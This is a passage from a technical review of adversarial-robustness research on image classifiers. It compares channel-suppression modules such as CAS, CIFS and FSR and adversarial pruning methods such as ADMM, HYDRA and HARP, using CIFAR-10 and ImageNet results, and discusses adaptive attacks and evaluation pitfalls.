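| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Weight for "cat" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Weight for "dog" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Average after multiplying by the "cat" weights | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

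The score is 1.05 for "cat" and 0.995 for "dog", so the module uses the "cat" weights. Channel 1 passes unchanged, channel 2 shrinks to a tenth of its size, and channel 3 shrinks to a fifth.

Bai and colleagues added CAS to three kinds of adversarial training: standard PGD training, TRADES, and MART, which gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, with perturbations of up to 8/255. C&W is a version of PGD that tries to lower the correct class's score relative to the highest-scoring other class.

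| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.27% | 46.50% | 48.97% | 41.90% |
| Standard + CAS | 86.79% | 48.88% | 53.33% | 44.74% |
| TRADES | 83.50% | 52.80% | 50.90% | 47.46% |
| TRADES + CAS | 85.83% | 55.99% | 67.17% | 48.38% |
| MART | 82.16% | 52.67% | 49.44% | 45.45% |
| MART + CAS | 86.95% | 54.37% | 63.16% | 46.39% |

Every figure improved, including clean accuracy, which robust training usually lowers. The multiplication also seemed necessary, because accuracy under PGD-20 fell to 44.20% with an auxiliary classifier that did not change the channels.

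But the size of the gain depends heavily on the attack. With TRADES, CAS appeared to add 16 points under C&W and less than one under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues attributed the C&W result to a wider gap between the scores of different classes. But if that gap made the network more robust, the network should also have resisted AutoAttack better.

CAS made an even larger difference against NAttack, a black-box attack that searches for adversarial examples by repeatedly querying the network. With standard adversarial training, CAS raised accuracy against this attack from 45.05% to 83.32%. But AutoAttack found errors on more than half the images for a network trained in the same way, so NAttack had missed most of the adversarial examples.

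### Fooling the auxiliary classifier

The weak point of CAS is its choice of weights at test time. In the example, suppose an attacker changes the image so that channel 3's average rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The "cat" score becomes 1.07 and the "dog" score 1.105, so the module switches to the "dog" weights. The averages it passes on change from 0.90, 0.02 and 0.13 to 0.18, 0.10 and 0.83, which means it now suppresses the channel that supports the right answer and keeps the one that supports the wrong answer.

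This switch is as abrupt as the swaps in k-winners-take-all. Until it happens, the gradient of the final output is computed with the "cat" weights fixed, so an attacker can't tell from the gradient that a small change to channel 3 would replace them.

The training method probably makes the problem worse. During training, the module always uses the true class's weights, even when the auxiliary classifier is wrong. The later layers can therefore learn to detect which class's weights the module used and output that class. At test time, they would then output whatever class the auxiliary classifier predicts. Bai and colleagues did observe that a module near the end of the network makes predictions very similar to the final ones.

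Their own attacks targeted the final and auxiliary losses together, using the same β as in training. That is a reasonable adaptive attack, but stronger ones exist. When they tried Margin Decomposition, accuracy with standard adversarial training was 49.56% when the attack targeted the combined loss and 46.27% when it targeted the auxiliary loss alone. With MART, the figures were 55.75% and 49.89%.

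Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose the balance. They tested a ResNet-18 with two CAS modules using 100-step PGD:

| What the attack targets | Accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.24% |
| Final output and auxiliary classifiers equally | 56.02% |
| Mostly the auxiliary classifiers (10 to 1) | 47.70% |
| Both auxiliary classifiers only | 46.55% |
| The earlier auxiliary classifier only | 43.22% |
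| The later auxiliary classifier only | 87.72% |

The clean accuracy of this network was 86.73%, so an attack on the final output made it more accurate, which is a clear sign of a misleading gradient. The attack on the later module failed in the same way, probably because the earlier module had already applied its chosen weights. The attack on the earlier module reduced accuracy to below the 44.72% of the same network without CAS.

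Bai and colleagues had also attacked a module on its own and found 47.99% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above their plain network's 46.50%. In the equivalent test, Yan and colleagues found 45.29%, slightly below their plain network's 46.62%. The two results may differ because of the number of modules or the training settings, but neither supports a large gain.

Bai and colleagues also tested CAS against the attacks that had defeated k-winners-take-all and stochastic activation pruning. CAS kept 53.20% accuracy under averaged PGD and 56.47% when the attack averaged over randomness, which they took as evidence that it was robust. Both figures are higher than the 48.88% under PGD-20, so these attacks were weaker against CAS than ordinary PGD. They were designed for other defences, so they weren't adaptive attacks on CAS.

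### Using the two most likely classes

Yan and colleagues designed Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS) to depend less on a single predicted class. CIFS also adds a small classifier, called a probe network, to a layer, but it computes the channel multipliers from the two classes with the highest scores.

Let a and b be those classes and p the probe's scores. The relevance of channel i is

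gᵢ = ∂(pₐ + p_b)/∂δᵢ

where δᵢ is a small number added to every value in the channel. A positive gᵢ means that raising the channel would raise the two scores in total. In training, the true class replaces the top prediction.

CIFS then converts each relevance into a non-negative multiplier. Yan and colleagues tried three functions, which the table applies to invented relevances:

| Function | Formula | g = 1.0 | g = 0.2 | g = −0.5 | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
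|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, α = 10 | 1/(1 + exp(−αgᵢ)) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 49.87% |
| Softplus, α = 5 | (1/α) · log(1 + exp(αgᵢ)) | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 50.38% |
| Softmax, T = 1 | exp(gᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/T) | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 51.23% |

The sigmoid acts almost like a switch, turning off channels that count against the two classes and leaving most others unchanged. The softplus and softmax also favour channels with higher relevance. Without any of these functions, the network had 46.64% accuracy. Suppressing the opposing channels thus accounted for most of the measured gain, and favouring the more relevant of the remaining channels added at most 1.4 points.

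The earlier example shows why using the top two classes is better than using only the top one. If the probe is a linear classifier that reads the channel averages, each channel's relevance is the sum of its weights for the two classes, which gives 1.2, 0.6 and 1.3. The attack put "dog" ahead of "cat", but the same two classes are still on top, so these sums don't change. CIFS would therefore apply the same multipliers before and after the attack, and the later layers could still predict "cat".

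This works only if the true class stays in the top two. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD-20, the true class came first for 46.62% of images, in the top two for 71.71% and in the top three for 81.60%. Yan and colleagues compared versions of CIFS that used one, two or three classes:

| Classes used | Clean accuracy | Probe's accuracy when attacked | Final accuracy when the attack targets the probe | Final accuracy under the adaptive attack |
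|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.63% | 47.24% | 47.24% | 47.24% |
| 2 | 83.86% | 48.72% | 54.96% | 51.23% |
| 3 | 83.49% | 47.59% | 55.39% | 49.91% |

With one class, the three robust accuracies were identical, as expected if the later layers repeat the probe's answer, which they seem to do in CAS. With two classes, the final layers correctly classified about 6% of the images on which the attack had fooled the probe. Adding a third class brings in more channels that support wrong answers, and the adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often.

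The main comparison used two CIFS modules with softmax multipliers. For each attack, Yan and colleagues weighted the probes against the final output in several ways and kept the most damaging weighting. The AutoAttack results cover only two of that suite's attacks, Auto-PGD and Square Attack, on 2,000 images.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training alone | With CAS | With CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
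| Clean accuracy | 84.56% | 86.73% | 83.86% |
| PGD-100 | 44.72% | 43.22% | 48.70% |
| AutoAttack, partial | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% |
| PGD-100, best epoch instead of last | 49.47% | 45.69% | 49.76% |

CIFS raised accuracy by four points under PGD-100 and by about two under the partial AutoAttack, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. It was also much more robust than CAS to changes in the attack's target. Its accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 52.8% whether PGD-100 targeted the final output, the probes or a mixture.

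However, the last row shows that the gain under PGD-100 almost disappears if training stops at the best epoch. Most of the gain from CIFS therefore came from preventing robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy late in adversarial training. Stopping early achieves nearly the same result without a new module. In a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the plain version did better at its best epoch, with 54.17% against 52.03% for CIFS. Yan and colleagues suggested that suppressing channels had reduced the network's capacity.

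The effect of CIFS also depended on the kind of adversarial training. Adding CIFS to TRADES lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 48.83% to 43.65%. TRADES alone was about as robust as CIFS with standard adversarial training, and the combination of CIFS and TRADES was less robust than either.

### Recovering information from suppressed features

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argued in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* that suppression discards useful information, because an activation distorted by an attack may still contain evidence for the correct class that a network might learn to recover. Their module, FSR, works on individual activations instead of whole channels and has two parts.

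The separation network gives every activation a robustness score r. A mask m turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1. Training adds random noise to this step, but at test time the noise cancels and the mask reduces to

m = 1/(1 + exp(−r/τ))

With τ set to 0.1, this is the same function as the sigmoid in CIFS. It maps a score of 0.5 to 0.99 and a score of −0.5 to 0.01. The mask splits the activations f into a robust part f₊ = m∘f and a non-robust part f₋ = (1 − m)∘f, where ∘ multiplies matching entries.

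A recalibration network R then computes a correction from the non-robust part. The module adds this correction where the mask is low and puts the two parts back together:

output = f₊ + f₋ + (1 − m)∘R(f₋) = f + (1 − m)∘R(f₋)

The two parts add up to the original activations, so FSR removes nothing directly. It only adds a correction, which may cancel a harmful activation, strengthen it or change its sign.

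Two additional losses train the module through an auxiliary classifier. The separation loss rewards predicting the true class from f₊ and the most likely wrong class from f₋, so that misleading activations end up in f₋. The recalibration loss rewards predicting the true class from the corrected f₋.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FSR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.11% to 46.41% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.02% to 81.46%. Kim and colleagues attributed the loss to the fact that natural images contain no deliberate distortions, so correcting these images can remove useful information. FSR raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.6 points with TRADES and 2.3 points with MART, and clean accuracy rose slightly with MART.

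They also removed each part of the module in turn:

| Version | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 44.11% |
| Separation only, discarding the non-robust part | 44.96% |
| Recalibration only, applied to all activations | 45.47% |
| Both | 46.41% |

The results support the claim that correcting activations is better than discarding them. But more than half of the total gain came from recalibration without separation, which amounts to adding a few layers with their own classification loss. FSR increases the number of weights in a ResNet-18 by 11%, so some of its benefit may come from extra capacity.

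FSR passed several standard checks for gradient masking. Its accuracy fell as the attack took more steps, and it fell to 0% when the perturbation had no limit. Black-box attacks were also weaker than the strongest white-box ones. Kim and colleagues did not report an attack aimed at the separation network or its auxiliary classifier, the closest equivalent to the attack that exposed the weakness of CAS.

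### Tests by other researchers

Kim and colleagues included CAS and CIFS in their comparison, and Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, later tested all three modules using the original code and recommended settings. Four papers therefore give AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training:

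| Tested by | No module | CAS | CIFS | FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 41.90% | 44.74% | – | – |
| Yan and colleagues, partial AutoAttack | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 44.11% | 44.23% | 43.94% | 46.41% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 44.28% | 43.40% | 43.65% | 45.92% |

Neither CAS nor CIFS gave a clear improvement in anyone else's tests. The plain network's results are similar in the last three rows, so a different baseline can't explain why CIFS lost its two-point advantage. The baseline probably does matter for CAS. Bai and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, compared with 100 to 120 in the other papers, and their plain network ended up less robust than the others. At its best epoch, it reached 46.58%, and CAS added only 0.8 points.

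Gonçalves and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 18 combinations of two architectures, three datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS were less robust than the plain network in every combination, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. FSR was more robust than the plain network in 14 combinations, by up to 1.6 points, and less robust in four, by up to 1.8 points.

Testing only with PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack, would have suggested that CIFS worked. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFS raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-100 from 47.51% to 49.45% but lowered it under AutoAttack.

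Neither research group that ran these tests designed CAS or CIFS, but each was promoting its own module and found it to be the best. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, so differences of half a point mean little. The consistent losses for CAS and CIFS are more convincing. AutoAttack is a fixed test, and a dedicated attack on the auxiliary classifiers could only lower their scores further.

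### Scaling down is not the same as removing

Most of these methods do not make a network sparse in the strict sense, although they are often described as suppressing or deactivating channels. CAS multiplies channels by ordinary classifier weights, which can be negative or greater than 1. A weight of −2 doubles a channel's strength and reverses its sign. CIFS avoids negative multipliers, but its three functions never reach exactly zero. It still left many channels almost inactive. With the sigmoid, most opposing channels had average activations below 5% of the layer's largest, whereas without CIFS they were above 10%.

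Scaling a channel down is different from setting it to zero because later layers can undo a fixed reduction. If a module always scales a channel by 0.1, the next layer can learn weights ten times as large, restoring the attacker's influence through that channel. The next layer cannot recover a channel that is exactly zero. Multipliers that vary between images are harder to undo, but they give the attacker another part of the network to manipulate. Scaling also saves no computation, because the network still computes every channel.

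There is little evidence that strict zeros would work better. Kim and colleagues replaced FSR's gradual mask with one containing only zeros and ones, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.41% to 44.26%. FSR still corrects the activations it separates and adds them back, so this isn't a pure test of removal. Such a mask is also harder to train because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Gonçalves and colleagues made a closer comparison with their own module, A3. It sorts channels into two groups and multiplies each group by a factor between 0 and 1. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different operations in place of the scaling:

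| Version | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| A3, scaling both groups | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| A3, setting one group to zero | 51.02% | 46.55% |
| A3, setting the other group to zero | 19.65% | 15.13% |
| A3, switched off | 51.56% | 46.72% |

Scaling beat removal, but under AutoAttack it was only 0.6 points better than switching the module off, compared with 7.1 points under PGD-20. This suggests that scaling mostly makes the network harder for PGD to attack. With the module off, A3 kept 2.4 of the 3.0 points it had gained over plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, so those 2.4 points must come from the weights learned during training with A3.

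## Pruning weights while preserving robustness

Papers on pruning, which deletes weights permanently, make two different claims. Some claim that pruning itself makes a network harder to fool, as Guo and colleagues found for moderate pruning of networks with ordinary training. Most make only the weaker claim that an adversarially trained network can lose most of its weights and stay nearly as robust. The weaker claim has much better support, even though adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training and so should leave fewer weights to spare.

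### Why small weights can matter under attack

The standard procedure is to train a dense network, delete the weights with the smallest absolute values, and then train the remaining weights further (fine-tuning). This relies on small weights having little effect on the output. It usually works after ordinary training, which leaves many weights close to zero.

*Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu et al., 2019) compared VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, and found that adversarial training leaves fewer small weights. Pruning an adversarially trained network at the same rate therefore removes larger weights.

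A weight's size can also be a misleading guide to its importance for robustness. Suppose a unit computes a − 0.1b, where b is almost always zero for unaltered images. Deleting the weight of −0.1 barely changes clean accuracy. But if an attack raises a by 0.3 and b by 3, the two changes cancel only when that weight is present. Without it, the attack raises the unit's output by 0.3. Fine-tuning can repair this only if the remaining weights can cancel the change instead.

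In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) pruned an adversarially trained VGG-16 by removing the weights smallest in magnitude. With 99% of its weights removed, the network lost about a quarter of its clean accuracy and a third of its robust accuracy, even after fine-tuning. When they instead used adversarial training to select which weights to keep, the pruned network kept many small weights in place of larger ones.

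### Pruning during adversarial training with ADMM

Ye and colleagues kept weight size as the criterion but changed the weights first, so that deleting the small ones would do less harm. Their objective is adversarial training with a limit on the number of nonzero weights:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with at most kᵢ nonzero weights in layer i

Gradient descent can't handle such a limit directly. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) gets around this by keeping two copies of the weights, a dense copy θ and a sparse copy z, and pulling them together. It repeats three steps:

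1. Train θ on adversarial examples, with a penalty of (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖² for straying from the sparse copy.
2. Set z to θ + u, then keep only the kᵢ largest entries in each layer.
3. Add a multiple of θ − z to u, which strengthens the pull wherever the copies still disagree.

Suppose a layer has the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, only two can be kept, and u starts at zero. The sparse copy is then 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0, and the penalty pulls the last two weights towards zero. If the third weight is important under attack, the adversarial loss counteracts this pull. If that weight grows to 0.6, it replaces −0.5 in the sparse copy. By the end, the weights left out of the sparse copy should be close to zero, so deleting them changes little.

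The main experiments deleted whole filters. This table compares ResNets on CIFAR-10 that ADMM pruned from the widest network with ResNets of the same width that had adversarial training from the start. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255:

| Share of the filters in each layer | Pruned from the widest network | Trained at that width |
|---|---|---|
| All | – | 82.71% / 49.31% |
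| 1/2 | 81.83% / 48.00% | 77.26% / 47.28% |
| 1/4 | 78.85% / 47.19% | 77.35% / 44.99% |
| 1/8 | 71.80% / 42.86% | 71.16% / 42.45% |
| 1/16 | 64.17% / 37.99% | 57.16% / 34.40% |

When the network keeps a quarter of the filters in each layer, a layer also receives a quarter as many input channels from the one before it, so about a sixteenth of its weights remain. Removing roughly 94% of the weights in this way lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points.

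Ye and colleagues concluded that a small network cannot become both accurate and robust unless it starts out large. This was true of their smallest MNIST network, which nearly always got stuck at 11.35% accuracy, the score for answering "1" every time. Pruning a network four times as wide to the same size gave 89.41% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3. But in the CIFAR-10 table, starting large adds 0.4 to 3.6 points of robust accuracy, which is useful but far from essential. The figures are also slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the loss on the test images to choose which epoch to report.

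### HYDRA: learning which weights to keep

Sehwag and colleagues dropped the assumption that small weights are unimportant. HYDRA starts from an adversarially trained network and searches for the best mask m of zeros and ones while the weights θ stay fixed:

minimise over m: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ∘m, x + δ, y) ], with at most k ones in m

Each weight gets an importance score. The network classifies images using only the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values. Training updates every score, including those of weights outside the current mask, so a weight that dropped out early can return. After 20 epochs the mask becomes permanent, and the surviving weights get 100 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Every layer has the same pruning rate.

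The starting scores matter a great deal. HYDRA makes them proportional to the weights, so the search begins with the weight-size mask and improves on it. With random starting scores, robust accuracy at 99% pruning was only about 36.5%, against 41.7% for HYDRA. These are the main results for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, again as clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255:

| Pruning rate | By weight size | HYDRA |
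|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 82.7% / 51.9% | 82.7% / 51.9% |
| 90% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 80.5% / 49.5% |
| 95% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 78.9% / 48.7% |
| 99% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

AutoAttack gave 48.3% for the dense network and 44.8% at 95% pruning, so the loss of robustness was about the same under the stronger test.

How much robustness a network loses to pruning depends on its size and on the task. At 90% pruning, a WideResNet-28-4 lost 2.0 points of robust accuracy, while the much wider WideResNet-28-10 lost 0.3. On ImageNet, pruning a ResNet-50 by 95% reduced its accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 32.0% to 21.4%. Removing filters was much more damaging than removing single weights. Removing half of the VGG-16's filters reduced its robust accuracy from about 51% to 38.0%.

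### HARP: learning how much to prune each layer

A uniform pruning rate removes the same fraction of weights from small and large layers. At a rate of 99.9%, the first layer of a VGG-16 keeps about two of its 1,728 weights to process the whole image, while a later layer with 2.4 million weights keeps about 2,400.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, let training set the rates as well. Their method, HARP, learns an importance score for each weight, as HYDRA does, and a number r for each layer that determines the share of weights it keeps. Together these give the mask M. With S for the scores, the objective is

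minimise over r and S: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ∘M, x + δ, y) ] + γ · max( weights kept / target − 1, 0 )

If the target is 1% of the weights and the network still keeps 3%, the last factor is 2. This factor is zero once the network reaches the target, so further deletion isn't rewarded. HARP keeps at least a tenth of the target share in every layer, so it can't remove a layer entirely.

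HARP also starts from an adversarially trained network. At first γ is small and robustness dominates. It then rises in steps until the network reaches its target size. This stage takes 20 epochs, and 100 epochs of fine-tuning follow. The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Adversarial training | Dense | ADMM, 99% pruned | HYDRA, 99% pruned | HARP, 99% pruned | HYDRA, 99.9% pruned | HARP, 99.9% pruned |
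|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.30% | 37.64% | 40.89% | 45.58% | 23.97% | 34.32% |
| TRADES | 49.48% | 36.69% | 41.99% | 45.53% | 24.18% | 32.32% |
| MART | 46.39% | 36.68% | 42.08% | 44.89% | 23.78% | 34.95% |

With standard adversarial training, HARP removed 99% of the weights without reducing robust accuracy, though clean accuracy fell from 82.89% to 80.13%. With TRADES, robust accuracy fell by four points. At this size, all three HARP networks had robust accuracy near 45%, regardless of where they started, so pruning appears to preserve robustness only when the dense network's robust accuracy is relatively low.

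Most of HARP's advantage over HYDRA at 99% sparsity comes from how much it prunes each layer. Zhao and Wressnegger gave HYDRA the layer pruning rates from LAMP, a formula that calculates them from the sizes of the weights without any training. On the ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, this raised HYDRA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.84% to 50.07%, close to HARP's 50.36%. At 99.9% sparsity, learning the rates helped more, and HARP reached 39.39% compared with 35.91% for HYDRA with LAMP's rates.

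ImageNet was again much harder. A ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 28.79% to 22.57% at 90% pruning and 11.24% at 99%. LAMP's rates made HYDRA worse on ImageNet, so a formula that works on a small dataset may not work on a large one.

### Twin-Rep: training each weight as a product

ADMM has to balance two pressures, since a strong pull towards sparsity hurts robustness and a weak one leaves too many large weights to delete. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, tried to avoid the conflict by changing how the network represents its weights. Twin-Rep writes every weight as a product of two trainable numbers:

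θ = W₁∘W₂

and trains both factors on the usual adversarial loss, with no added penalty for being dense:

minimise over W₁ and W₂: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(W₁∘W₂, x + δ, y) ]

After several epochs, it deletes the weights with the smallest products and finishes training the rest. It then multiplies the factors together, so the finished network is no larger than usual.

The product makes small weights smaller because the loss changes each factor in proportion to the other. If the two factors are equal, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 under the same gradient, but weight decay still shrinks both by the same fraction at every step. A small weight therefore drifts towards zero unless the gradient is strong enough to counteract the decay, so removing it during pruning changes the network little.

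These are results under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Both methods used an extra 500,000 unlabelled images that another model had labelled:

| Network | Pruning rate | HYDRA | Twin-Rep |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90% | 45.5% | 47.1% |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 90% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 99% | 42.8% | 42.9% |

The dense VGG-16 in the HYDRA experiments, which was trained with the same extra images, reached 48.3%. Twin-Rep scored about one point lower than this at 90% pruning and six points lower at 99%. It clearly outperformed HYDRA on the VGG-16 but had no lead on the WideResNet.

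To delete whole channels, Li and colleagues used a different product, in which an extra matrix mixes a layer's output channels during training. This lets the surviving channels absorb information from those that will be deleted.

### Adversarial Neural Pruning

In *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019) deleted features to make a network more robust, whereas the methods so far delete weights to make it smaller. They conjectured that adversarial examples work mainly by distorting a network's internal features, so they scored each feature by how far it shifts under attack. A term in the training loss reduces these shifts, and a Bayesian procedure learns to prune the features that shift most. They reported higher robust accuracy and higher clean accuracy than earlier methods, with a fraction of the weights.

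The robustness result depended on a mistake in the test. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the released code rescales each image to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which puts many values below 0 or above 1. The attack, however, still clipped its changes to the range from 0 to 1, and this made the adversarial examples weaker. They trained a VGG-16 with the method twice, changing only how the code scaled the images:

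| Image scaling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 88.18% | 56.21% |
| Mean 0, variance 1 (repeated) | 88.34% | 57.33% |
| 0 to 1 | 76.30% | 31.10% |

The corrected figure may somewhat understate the method's performance, because nobody had tuned its settings for the new scale. But a plain adversarially trained VGG-16 in the same study reached 47.60% accuracy under ten-step PGD. No good evidence remains that pruning the features that shift most makes a network more robust.

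### A common test for pruning methods

These papers used different networks, training data and attacks, so their figures are hard to compare. *Adversarial pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field and tested its methods under the same conditions. Its results are the best evidence available on how well pruned networks keep their robustness.

They found 26 methods and sorted them first by when pruning happens. Fifteen prune a network that has already had its main training, including ADMM, HYDRA and HARP. Six look for a mask before the main training, and five, including Twin-Rep, prune while it is under way. The taxonomy then records how each method prunes:

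- whether it can delete single weights (21 methods), whole structures such as filters (13), or both;
- whether every layer has the same pruning rate (11) or the rates can differ (15);
- what decides which weights go, such as their size, their size after a step that shrinks the unimportant ones, or a learned score.

Only nine of the 26 original papers had used AutoAttack, and several of those had run it on just a few of their networks. Piras and colleagues attacked every pruned network with AutoAttack at 8/255, using the entire test set. They pruned ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN with ten methods that delete single weights and four that delete filters. HYDRA had to do without its extra training images. Here are the CIFAR-10 results for deleting single weights:

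| Method | ResNet-18, dense | 90% | 95% | 99% | VGG-16, dense | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% | 41.59% | 39.92% | 38.44% | 31.30% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% | 42.78% | 43.81% | 42.61% | 35.56% |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% | 45.09% | 42.83% | 41.21% | 42.02% |
| Twin-Rep | – | 42.93% | 41.47% | 36.10% | – | 41.84% | 40.81% | 38.49% |
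| Weight size | – | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% | – | 35.54% | 32.47% | 27.52% |
| Weight size with LAMP rates | – | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% | – | 40.12% | 37.81% | 33.07% |

HARP was still strong at extreme pruning rates. At 99%, it beat HYDRA by more than six points on both networks. The only other method above 40% at that rate was FlyingBird, which changes its mask during training and also adjusts each layer's pruning rate. At 90% and 95%, however, HYDRA was slightly ahead of HARP on the VGG-16.

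HARP's claim to preserve the dense network's robustness is harder to judge. On the ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell by the same amount, about four points, whether HARP removed 90% or 99% of the weights, while clean accuracy rose from 81.30% to more than 83%. If deletion were the cause, removing 99% should have lowered robust accuracy further, since it leaves only a tenth as many weights as removing 90%. A change in training is a more likely cause. The dense network's clean and robust accuracies are identical to those Zhao and Wressnegger reported for TRADES, and fine-tuning with standard adversarial training would tend to raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

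The other rankings only partly held up. HYDRA clearly beat ADMM on the VGG-16, but on the ResNet-18 it was ahead only at a pruning rate of 99%, although it had started from a more robust dense network. Twin-Rep beat HYDRA on the VGG-16 at 99%, as Li and colleagues had reported, but did worse than HYDRA in all the other comparisons in the table. When the methods deleted filters instead of individual weights, Twin-Rep was the best in every CIFAR-10 test. On the ResNet-18 at a pruning rate of 90%, it scored 44.30%, compared with 41.59% for HARP and 37.30% for ADMM.

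Many of the original robustness figures were too high. Twin-Rep's paper reported 49.30% for a ResNet-18 at 90% pruning, but AutoAttack reduced this to 42.93%. For ADMM, the published figure was 47.00% at 93.75% pruning, while the benchmark found 43.68% at 90%. Most of the gap is probably due to the difference between PGD and AutoAttack, which affects dense networks too. In the HARP experiments, the dense ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training had 50.05% under PGD and 45.30% under AutoAttack. PGD therefore doesn't seem to overstate robustness more for pruned networks than for dense ones, and the estimates of how much robustness pruning removes are more trustworthy than the accuracies themselves.

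The last two rows of the table suggest that much of the complexity in this field is unnecessary. Pruning by weight size at LAMP's rates requires no optimisation, yet with 99% of the ResNet-18's weights removed, it came within two points of HYDRA and beat Twin-Rep. It closed about four-fifths of the gap between plain weight-size pruning and HYDRA.

Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, came to a similar view from experiments with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They compared five ways of choosing what to prune, including random choice, and found that the choice made little difference after fine-tuning. Robust accuracy fell with all five as the pruning rate rose. The choice must matter at some rates, since pruning by weight size alone and HARP differ by 15 points at 99%. But the result supports the idea that adversarial fine-tuning restores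 most of the robustness lost to pruning. Their own method focuses on how much to prune each layer. It measures how much perturbing a layer's weights raises the adversarial loss, and prunes the sensitive layers less.

The most robust method in the benchmark depended on the perturbation budget: HARP did best against small changes, FlyingBird around 8/255 and HYDRA against larger ones. Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of two other methods, and ADMM failed to train on some SVHN networks. The benchmark also provides little evidence about large datasets, since on ImageNet it covers only HARP and HYDRA, which scored 23.35% and 21.36% at 90% pruning. It includes no transformers.

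### Does pruning itself add robustness?

Some pruned networks in these studies were more robust than the dense networks they came from. Sehwag and colleagues reported that pruning 90% of a WideResNet-28-4 trained on SVHN raised its accuracy under PGD from 60.1% to 62.8%. Li and colleagues later tested what appears to be the same network, since its clean accuracy was also 94.4%. Its accuracy was 88.8% under FGSM, 43.9% under 50-step PGD, 38.3% under 100-step PGD and 30.6% under AutoAttack. This steep fall under stronger attacks means that the original test missed a large share of the adversarial examples, so the apparent gain of 2.7 points is not evidence that pruning made the network more robust.

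AutoAttack did confirm some of the gains in the benchmark. On SVHN, HARP raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 42.08% to 45.39% at 90% pruning and 45.95% at 95%. But the pruned networks had many more epochs of adversarial training than the dense one, and here too the dense network's figures match those of a network trained with TRADES. Without giving the dense network the same extra training, nobody can tell whether the gains came from deleting weights or from the additional epochs.

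Sehwag and colleagues also pruned a small CIFAR-10 network trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that proves a bound on the worst-case loss instead of running an attack. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 45.5% before pruning and between 45.9% and 46.1% afterwards. A weak attack can't explain this gain, because certified accuracy doesn't depend on an attack. The gain was the same at a pruning rate of 10% as at 90%, which suggests that it came from the extra training rather than from sparsity.

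In one experiment, HYDRA's search deleted half the weights of a VGG-16 with ordinary training, without fine-tuning the rest. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 43.5%, compared with 51.9% for a dense network with adversarial training. Deleting weights can therefore make a network much more robust. However, the search chose the mask by training on adversarial examples, so it is a form of adversarial training that switches weights off instead of adjusting them. The result gives no reason to expect robustness from a mask chosen for any other purpose.

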